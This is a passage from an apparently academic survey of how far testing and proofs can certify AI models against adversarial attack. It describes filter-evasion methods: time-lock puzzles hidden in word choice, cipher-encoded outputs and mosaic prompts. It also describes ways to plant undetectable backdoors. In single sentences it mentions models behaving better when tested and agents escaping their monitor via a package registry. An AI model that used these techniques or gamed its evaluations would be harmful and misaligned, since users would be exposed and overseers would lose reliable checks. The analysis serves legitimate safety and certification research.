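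The proof considers a policy that forbids some set of prompts. This set is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. The proof also needs a checker, which is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof of it and accepts only valid proofs. The statement to prove is

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits,

where x is one of the forbidden prompts. T must be true for infinitely many of them. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.

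A program could search through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, then print x and stop. The program is the same for every n except for the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest takes 5,000 bits and n is 10,000, the whole program is about 5,014 bits long. If it printed an x, it would have printed something that, according to a valid proof, no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print. That is impossible, so the checker never accepts a proof of T for any x, even though T is true for infinitely many x. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

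The reasoning about T is sound, but the conclusion about prompts does not follow from it. The objections below, and the later ones to the undecidability arguments, are mine unless I cite a published work.

T is about how long a program must be to print x, not whether the policy forbids x. Suppose someone sends a forbidden request followed by a million random letters. It may be impossible to prove that no short program prints exactly that text, but a filter can detect the request at the beginning and block the message.

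The search program in the proof also has to go through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length, so it must be able to tell which prompts are forbidden. A program that can do that is already a perfect filter, so the proof assumes what it supposedly rules out.

A filter that refuses every prompt shows the problem. Its policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem covers it, yet nobody can evade it. Amer and colleagues also note that a filter that blocks all of a model's outputs lets nothing forbidden through. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem also applies to a policy that forbids only prompts containing the word "bomb", which a simple word search enforces perfectly. People could still ask about explosives in other words, which would show that the policy was poor, but they would not have evaded it.

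A conclusion like Vassilev's holds for some policies. Amer and colleagues call a policy decidable if a program can always determine whether an output breaks it. They prove that, for a model that can output any string, a filter can block all the forbidden outputs and none of the permitted ones when the policy is decidable, but not otherwise. With an undecidable policy, a filter that never blocks anything permitted must let infinitely many forbidden outputs through. A policy can forbid infinitely many outputs and still be decidable, so the number of forbidden outputs doesn't by itself make mistakes unavoidable.

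Vassilev has a second theorem for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once (their context window), but it is less well supported. With a limit on length there are only finitely many prompts, and a program can print any of them by containing a copy. T is therefore false for every prompt once n is somewhat greater than the length of the longest prompt. That leaves finitely many true statements of this form, so a checker could contain a list of them all. The list would be extremely long and nobody knows how to compile it, but the theorem is about every checker, including one that contains the list.

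The same paper also argues, more convincingly for real systems, that no organisation has the resources to try every prompt that fits in a modern context window. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem, and neither does NIST's practical advice, which recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

### Undecidability and a model of fixed size

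A question about programs is undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly in every case. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that whether a program will ever stop is undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

The proof builds one program from another. Suppose a detector could determine whether any given program would ever delete a user's files. To find out whether a program M ever stops, someone could write a new program that runs M in the background and deletes the files if M stops. The detector's result for the new program would show whether M stops, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every M, so the detector cannot exist. Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return, but Amer and colleagues prove a version for actions such as deleting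 files.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem to argue against relying on filters. Language models can write programs, so a filter that had to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one would have to solve an undecidable problem. Spelda and Stritecky cite this as an "ultimate formal obstacle" to fixing a model's weaknesses with filters, but Glukhov and colleagues write that the result "does not technically apply" in practice, because real inputs, outputs and computer memory are finite.

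They give a different proof for outputs of limited length, based on codes that a user can reverse. For example, if a model shifts each letter back three places, "attack" becomes "xqqxzh", which a user who knows the code can read. Suppose a filter allows text A and forbids text B. Some reversible code turns B into A, and the user might know that code and recover B from A, so the filter should forbid A too. The filter must therefore allow everything or forbid everything.

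This proof applies to finite systems, but it relies on a very broad definition of forbidden text. Under a suitable code, the word "yes" could stand for a complete bomb manual. The code would then have to contain the manual, so a user who had the code would learn nothing new from the chatbot. The letter shift is a more realistic threat, because the model puts the information into the output. A filter that checks only the output may miss it, but one that also checks the prompt might detect the request for a code.

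Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful, such as ransomware. A tester who judged each individual answer correctly would still miss this attack. To cover it, the tester would have to consider combinations of conversations, which far outnumber individual conversations.

Some papers from 2026 apply undecidability to certification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that no algorithm can always tell whether an AI system will keep its goal for ever. Their proof covers any class of systems that includes, for every possible program, a system that simulates the program and changes its own goal if the program stops. Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that approves programs after reading their code in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe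 program*. Running a program can confirm that it breaks a rule, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

These theorems are about unlimited classes of programs, whereas someone testing a chatbot has one model with fixed parameters. Its context window is finite, and so is the number of random seeds if the developer limits it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷ prompts that fill the window. If the length of each answer is also limited, a computer could in principle run them all. If someone could judge every answer, the result would be a proof. For agents, the number of cases is finite only if there are also limits on the length of a session and on what the agent can read and store elsewhere.

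Amer and colleagues reach a similar result for filters. For any limit on output length, an error-free filter exists, because in principle it could contain a list of the forbidden outputs. But if the policy is undecidable, no general method can produce the right filter from the limit alone.

Judging the answers can bring undecidability back. Pérez-Acle describes a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when the paper came out in November 2026, there is no such number. A chatbot could easily write this program. A tester who had all the chatbot's answers on file would still not know whether this one was harmful, at least if the policy covered anything the program might ever do. A policy that covered only the first hour of the program's run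 would avoid the problem, because the tester could run it for that long.

That solution can require a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that with a time limit of T steps, a checker that is always right needs roughly T steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, breaks the rule if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if it is "unsafe". A checker that finishes early will be wrong about this program. For programs that use m bits of memory, an always-correct checker may need about 2ᵐ steps. One gigabyte is about 8.6 billion bits, so for a program that uses that much memory, the number of steps would have about 2.6 billion digits.

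Somebody has to write such an awkward program on purpose, and difficult cases were rare in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs. In an evasion attack, the attacker may write an awkward prompt on purpose, but the developer supplies the model. Unless someone has hidden a flaw in the model, there is no reason to expect that it was designed to defeat its checker. The theorem therefore does not show that checking this particular model takes anywhere near 2ᵐ steps.

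Symons and Horner make another argument, which they apply to proofs as well as tests. Most software has to do arithmetic, and the basic axioms of arithmetic describe infinitely many different mathematical structures, including some with numbers beyond the ordinary ones. They argue that verifying the software would require checking each structure separately, which would take forever. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, as an algebraic proof about all even numbers does. Symons and Horner also report that a reviewer doubted whether a specification of ordinary arithmetic needs to include the structures with extra numbers.

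### Logical barriers and cost

Passing tests on some inputs does not logically prove that a model will withstand attacks on the others. This gap remains while even one input is untested, so a faster computer removes it only if the tester uses it to test every remaining input. Logic also limits general methods, since no program can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe, but that limit does not rule out certifying a particular model.

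Trying every input to a particular chatbot is possible in principle, but it would take too much time and computing power. Kang and Kim argue that the possibility in principle makes no practical difference to a defender, because a machine with billions of bits of memory has far too many states to check one by one. That is true of a general-purpose chatbot, but designers can sometimes reduce the number of tests needed by making the system simpler. If an AI system for benefit claims accepted only a form with four fields and 100 options in each, it would have 100 million possible inputs. At 1,200 tests a second, and with the system's random choices switched off, a provider could try them all in a day.

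Another option is to put a small, checkable program between the model and anything dangerous. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop it. An agent might be vulnerable to any number of prompt injections and still be unable to send money without the monitor's approval. In the July breach, however, the agents left through a package registry, a route their monitor did not control, according to Kang and Kim.

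A large number of cases is also less of an obstacle for methods that don't run them one at a time. Symons and Horner acknowledge that model checkers, which verify a design by reasoning mathematically about its possible states, have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states, far more than the 10³⁰ paths through their 1,000-line program. Spelda and Stritecky therefore have a good argument that nobody can cover a general-purpose chatbot by running tests, but it doesn't rule out certifying one by another method.

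## Proofs that attacks exist and can be hidden from tests

Testers cannot try every input, but that alone does not prove that the untried ones include an attack. Geometric proofs show that, under certain conditions, any classifier must have adversarial examples close to most of its inputs. Cryptographers have also proved that a dishonest trainer can plant an adversarial example near every input and that, under standard assumptions, there are settings in which no efficient test will reveal this.

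### Why errors can be close to almost everything

A sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions consists of all lists of 1,000 numbers whose squares add up to 1. With so many numbers sharing that total, each one is usually tiny, around 0.03 above or below zero. If we call the points whose first number is positive the northern half, nearly every southern point is therefore just below the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a known bound for it. The share of an n-dimensional sphere that is in the northern half, or within a distance ε of it, is at least

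1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is more than 99.5 per cent. On an ordinary globe, the same margin covers only about 55 per cent.

Suppose a classifier sorts the points of the 1,000-dimensional sphere into cats and dogs, and labels at least half the sphere "dog". Whatever the shape of the dog region, a theorem of geometry guarantees that the points in it or within 0.1 of it cover at least as much of the sphere as they would if the region were a hemisphere. If the real cats are spread evenly over half the sphere, at least 99 per cent of them are either already labelled "dog" or within 0.1 of a point that is.

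In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) relate a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. They trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. For any classifier that gets 1 per cent of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 (2.33/√500).

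One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack that followed the gradient found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network in the same experiment had a decision boundary fully defined by 500 numbers. The network made no errors if and only if all 500 were between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, it too passed 20 million random tests, but more than half of the numbers were outside that range, so anyone who could read them would have known that the network had errors. With unlimited training data, all 500 numbers ended up in the range, which proved that this version had no adversarial examples on either sphere.

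### What the theorems assume

The theorem about error rates does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem requires the classifier to label every possible input, so it may not apply to one that can answer "don't know", although an attacker could then try to force that answer. It also requires the data to be fairly spread out. If the cats are 100 times denser somewhere than they would be if spread evenly over the whole sphere, the guarantee drops from 99 per cent to 58 per cent, and at about 236 times it disappears.

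Real images are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of enlarging handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds thousands of dimensions, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool once the size of the change is scaled up with the picture. Their theorem for images is also weak when the attacker may change every pixel only slightly, and its main bound guarantees nothing when the limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255.

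Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to extend their result to handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the digits but was 6.59 away from the average digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone did not force its errors to be that close. Another objection, from *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), is that these arguments do not explain why small changes fool classifiers if natural images are in the middle of their class, far from any boundary.

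Human vision is the usual counterexample to theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable. A person naming what is in a picture is a kind of classifier, so a theorem that every classifier is fragile on natural images would apply to people too. Yet faint noise rarely makes people mistake a cat for a dog. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take this as a reason to doubt that the inevitability theorems describe natural data. They prove that a robust classifier can exist when the data concentrate in a small part of the input space.

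People also misclassify some attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that three members of the research team averaged about 90 per cent accuracy on small images that an attack had altered to fool a leading model. Some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object, so there was no right answer to preserve. The attack was also designed to fool the model, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further.

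The theorems therefore make adversarial examples plausible for real images but do not prove that they are inevitable. They also do not show that attacks are hard to find. If nearly every input had an error close by, a tester with a good search method could find many of them.

### A flaw that only its maker can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications the company has not seen. But the company has built in a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that will get the loan approved. The company could sell this service to applicants.

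The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the company's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would. A program is efficient if its running time does not grow too fast as the model gets larger.

Suppose that honest training would have produced a robust classifier, with no adversarial examples, while the company's version has an adversarial example near every input. No efficient test, including any not yet invented, can pass the robust classifier and fail the company's, because such a test would tell them apart. A cautious tester could fail both, but then the robust classifier could never be certified.

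Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to hide the backdoor from testers who can only send queries. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. It reads part of each input as a message and the least significant digits as a signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. Otherwise the classifier answers as before.

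Random testing has practically no chance of triggering this. At a common level of security, forging a signature takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, and a tester making a billion attempts a second for a century would complete about one part in 10²⁰ of them. Even a tester who caught several doctored applications could not use them to make another.

The construction works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification, though checking the signatures takes a lot of extra computation. A tester who could read the model's weights might notice the signature check but would not learn how to trigger the backdoor.

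### Hiding a flaw from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' other constructions hide the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data. One uses a network with a single hidden layer. An honest trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. Each hidden unit combines the input with its random weights and takes the cosine of the result. The classifier computes a sum of the cosines, weighted by the trained last layer, and approves the loan if the sum is positive.

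The dishonest trainer draws first-layer weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to any input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The total therefore changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly.

A tester would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to detect the pattern. An efficient solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on them. A similar backdoor for ReLU networks depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Researchers relate this to the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected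 points in a random network.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. Since no efficient program can tell these networks from honest ones, the same search should succeed on honest ones too, and a tester could rightly reject both. The cosine construction therefore proves that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who reads the weights, but not that it can be hidden in an otherwise robust network.

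Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction avoids this problem and applies to deep networks. However, it produces the opposite kind of adversarial example, in which two very different inputs get almost the same output. The trainer picks a key and then draws the first layer's weights so that the layer maps the key to nearly zero. Adding the key to an input changes the input a great deal but barely changes what the later layers receive. The construction requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

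The resulting weights have almost the same probability distribution as honest ones, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guess which network had the backdoor. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, so they can be attacked in principle. But if the lattice problems are hard, neither testers nor attackers can find the pairs efficiently.

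None of these proofs covers a large commercial chatbot. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse-PCA approach to already trained image classifiers. Researchers have also found a way to hide backdoors in language models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs, but it is still far too slow for practical use.

### The assumptions after December 2026

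The main results depend on the following assumptions, none of which anyone has proved:

| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier with room for a signature in its inputs | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLUs | Sparse PCA or planted clique is hard |
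| Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for stopping others from finding similar attacks |

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptography and that nobody expected them to. But on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

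The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot check each assumption directly. But the companies wrote that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the US standards for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Those standards include signature schemes, and a trainer needs just one secure scheme to hide a backdoor from testers who can only query the model.

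The lattice assumptions also appear to have survived. Anthropic had separately found a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but the backdoor proofs rely on lattices without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on these unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG also mentions attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, but those attacks are also on structured lattices. Neither document discusses sparse PCA or planted clique.

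### Prompt filters weaker than the model

Many chatbots have a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter is usually much smaller than the model, since running a second model of the same size on every prompt would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt without blocking harmless ones.

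The attack uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's solution is the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. Wherever several words would fit equally well, the choice of word can encode a small part of this hidden content. The model extracts the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

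The best-known puzzle requires repeatedly squaring a number, using the product of two large secret primes. Because RSA encryption uses the same kind of product and the December statement names no algorithms, the statement leaves the puzzle's status less clear than that of the lattice assumptions. Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, and Ball and colleagues consider how to base the theorem on other puzzles.

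The theorem requires a model that searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is contrived, but they note that attacks that once looked artificial have later caused real losses. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that an attacker used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is too broad for ordinary chatbots, because they prove it only for models built in this way. But a milder form of the problem is realistic, because a chatbot may be able to decode a cipher that its filter can't. To interpret everything the model can, a filter might have to be about as capable as the model.

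Filters that check the model's answer have more information than filters that check only the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that these can fail too, even if they run for longer than the model, but their proof uses an unusual definition of harm, in which an answer is harmful because of a message locked inside it that the filter doesn't have time to extract. The result is less relevant to a filter that checks for plain bomb-making instructions than to one that checks something like a complex business plan whose harmful effects appear only later.

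### Honest trainers and removing flaws without finding them

An obvious reply to the backdoor results is that most trainers are honest. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish planted flaws from natural adversarial examples, which anyone may be able to find and exploit without a key. Ordinary jailbreaks are natural in this sense, so the proofs give little reason to think that tests of an honestly trained model will miss jailbreaks that attackers could find.

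This reply is more useful to a developer that trusts its own staff and suppliers than to an outsider. The outsider wants a certificate partly to avoid relying on the trainer's claims, and a dishonest trainer will also claim to be honest.

Another reply is that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers, wrapping round to zero at some limit, but gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two answers, in which u cancels out.

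An attacker who knows that the program fails on one sum gains nothing, because the user never has to ask for that sum directly. Each of the three questions has a 15 per cent chance of being answered wrongly, so the final result is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be right after enough repetitions.

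This method needs only query access and no trust in the model, but the task must have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of the method work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. They also prove that no such method can work for every kind of data. Nobody has shown that recognising tumours or answering questions in a chat has a suitable structure.

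A more general defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to several copies of an input and combines the model's answers. The 2022 backdoor paper proposes it against backdoors triggered by small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change. A trainer can also corrupt all the answers around one chosen input, so that every noisy copy gets the same wrong answer. Further training does not reliably help either, because the trainer can build the network so that standard gradient-based training leaves its weights unchanged.

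### An assessor who did not train the model

An outside assessor can often only query a model through an online interface. If one-way functions exist, no practical number of queries can rule out that someone has planted an adversarial example near every input, unless the inputs are very small or the task has a helpful structure. This limit applies whether the assessor tries every input or certifies a stated region. To certify such a model, the assessor must rely on something other than the test results, such as trust in the trainer.

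An assessor with access to the weights would find a crude signature checker but not the lattice-based backdoors. Access to the training process could be more useful. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the trainer prove mathematically that it ran an agreed procedure. Since tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant a backdoor, the assessor would also have to supply them or check how the trainer generated them. Such proofs take far more work than the training itself. They suit a customer who knows exactly what training it wants, which a company that hires a developer for its expertise usually does not.

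The assessor can still bound the failure rate on ordinary inputs, because an undetectable backdoor must leave the model's output unchanged on nearly all of them. The bank could show that its classifier rarely misjudges typical loan applications, but that bound would not cover applications from people who had paid the company for the secret change.

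## What a clean test result proves statistically

To show that its classifier rarely misjudges typical applications, the bank in the loan example can run it on a random sample of them and count the mistakes. If the bank finds none, the classifier may still make mistakes on other applications, but the bank can calculate an upper limit on the error rate.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, one random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 299 tests would all pass just under 5 per cent of the time. A tester who runs 299 tests and sees no failure can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

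For other numbers of tests, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this "rule of three" in 1983. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure.

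The calculation still works when there are a few failures. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n tests and about 9.2/n with four, so four failures in 10,000 tests still keep the limit below 0.1 per cent.

The rule assumes that someone can recognise a failure. If an automated judge overlooks half of a chatbot's harmful answers, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated limit. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is 0.1, the correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A clean result on 520 such prompts then provides about as much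 evidence as one on 153 independent prompts, and the limit rises from roughly 0.6 to 2 per cent.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one test. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many of those were harmful. The rate per prompt can therefore be estimated at between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent, but the rate per response, which matters more to users, cannot be estimated from the published figures.

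### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at some worrying rate p, and that it fails at a lower, acceptable rate rp. In the main examples r is 0.5, because safety reports often claim to have halved a risk. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The new odds of the worrying hypothesis are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ₀. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 per cent, a clean result gives a Λ₀ of 0.07, so someone who started at even odds should now put the chance of the worrying rate at about 7 per cent. If the worrying rate is 0.1 per cent, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50 to 44 per cent.

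For any largest affordable number of tests N, there is a rate below which a clean result cannot shift the odds by a required factor τ:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

If we ask only that a clean result halve the odds, the boundary is about 0.27 per cent with 520 prompts. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as the most anyone could feasibly run, it is about 0.0014 per cent, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Nobody has measured the relevant rates well enough to know whether, for example, help with chemical weapons is that rare.

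Halving the odds is a modest requirement. Someone who considers the release of an unsafe model 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and who starts at even odds, should want a ratio of 0.01. These are the numbers of clean tests Kaur calculates, with r = 0.5 in the last two columns:

| Failure rate in question | To rule it out with 95 per cent confidence | To halve the odds | To cut the odds 100-fold |
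|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The exact boundary depends on Kaur's choices. If the alternative is a model that never fails, r is 0 and the boundary is half as high. The budget of 100,000 tests is also an assumption, and automated testers can exceed it, but running ten times as many tests lowers the boundary only tenfold.

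Kaur, who both defends and criticises benchmarks, calculates that if a 1 per cent failure rate is worrying, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure. This comparison can mislead, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. A tester would expect about five failures from the worrying model and two or three from the acceptable one, so a single failure is reassuring, even though it proves that an attack exists.

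Kaur also audits eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1 per cent. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would get a clean result on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time. The suites are worse for comparing models. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, AdvBench has a 23 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

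These figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate, so they do not rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight do not measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

### The case for random testing

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs drawn from a particular distribution, so someone has to choose that distribution. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that certification should centre on this choice. They criticised the draft AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality.

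Their argument starts from how developers make these models. A programmer who writes a sorting routine knows what each line should do and can sometimes prove that it works. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers with results nobody can predict, and a model that works on three or four inputs may fail on another that lies between them. They compare such a model to a knife trained on apples, broccoli and melons that turns out not to cut one variety of apple. The useful question is how likely the knife is to fail in a stated setting, such as a private kitchen in Europe, and testers can estimate that only by testing a random sample from that setting.

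They ask a provider to do three things. It must first define the application domain precisely enough that independent engineers would sample from it in the same way. For X-ray software, the definition might cover the type of machine, how patients are positioned and which patients are included. The provider must then derive minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis, turning the acceptable probability of each harm into a target for the model. Finally, it must test the finished model on independent random samples from the domain, and the developers must learn nothing about those samples beforehand.

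That last condition rules out a fixed official test set, because providers with money at stake would eventually train towards it. Nessler and colleagues also reject the idea that representative training data make a model fair or accurate, because training examples do not all affect the model equally. They argue that developers should be free to choose their training data as long as the finished model passes a valid test. They accept that such a test can require a very large number of samples. A tester may sample dangerous cases more often than they occur and adjust the result to compensate, but has to justify this mathematically.

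If a provider set its probabilistic threshold under the final Act at fewer than one misreading in 1,000 ordinary scans, an assessor could check it with about 3,000 fresh scans. Public chatbot benchmarks fall well short of this standard. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

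### Attackers do not draw at random

Nessler and colleagues concede that their method does not measure resistance to attack. Adversarial examples usually come from outside the intended domain, so a random sample from the domain will rarely include any. Random tests can check a chatbot's answers to typical first prompts, but Nessler and colleagues write that such tests do not predict how the model will respond when a user who dislikes an answer keeps rephrasing the request to get a different one. They suggest using random tests to check a narrower requirement, that a chatbot should not produce unethical material its user did not ask for.

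Even an attacker who cannot search intelligently has an advantage. Suppose a model fails on one input in 100,000, and the attacker tries a million varied prompts drawn from the same distribution the tester used. The probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

An attacker who can try a million prompts has less than a 5 per cent chance of success only if the model's failure rate is below about one in 19 million. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 58 million clean tests, or 58 for every prompt the attacker can try.

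An attacker who searches intelligently can find errors far more often than random testing does. Gilmer and colleagues' sphere network passed 20 million random tests, which put its failure rate on random inputs below about one in 7 million, yet a gradient attack still found errors. Once an attacker has a reliable jailbreak to reuse, the failure rate on that attacker's later prompts may be close to 100 per cent.

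The obvious remedy is to test with attackers. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to this case by treating a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds an attack on an unacceptably weak model, and q₀ the probability that it finds one on an acceptable model. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds of weakness by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean campaign cuts the odds ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to cut them as much if the worrying failure rate were 0.1 per cent. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five clean campaigns together cut the odds slightly less than ninefold. If both probabilities are 0.9, a clean campaign provides no evidence. The strength of the evidence from a red team's failure to find an attack therefore depends on the gap between the two probabilities, and can't be judged from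 the team's success rate against weak models alone.

To estimate q₁, the red team needs a model with a known weakness to practise on. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch the weakness. Even a high catch rate applies only to similar weaknesses. For Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, q₁ and q₀ are almost equal, so a clean result is practically no evidence that a model lacks such a backdoor. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also make the measured q₁ too high.

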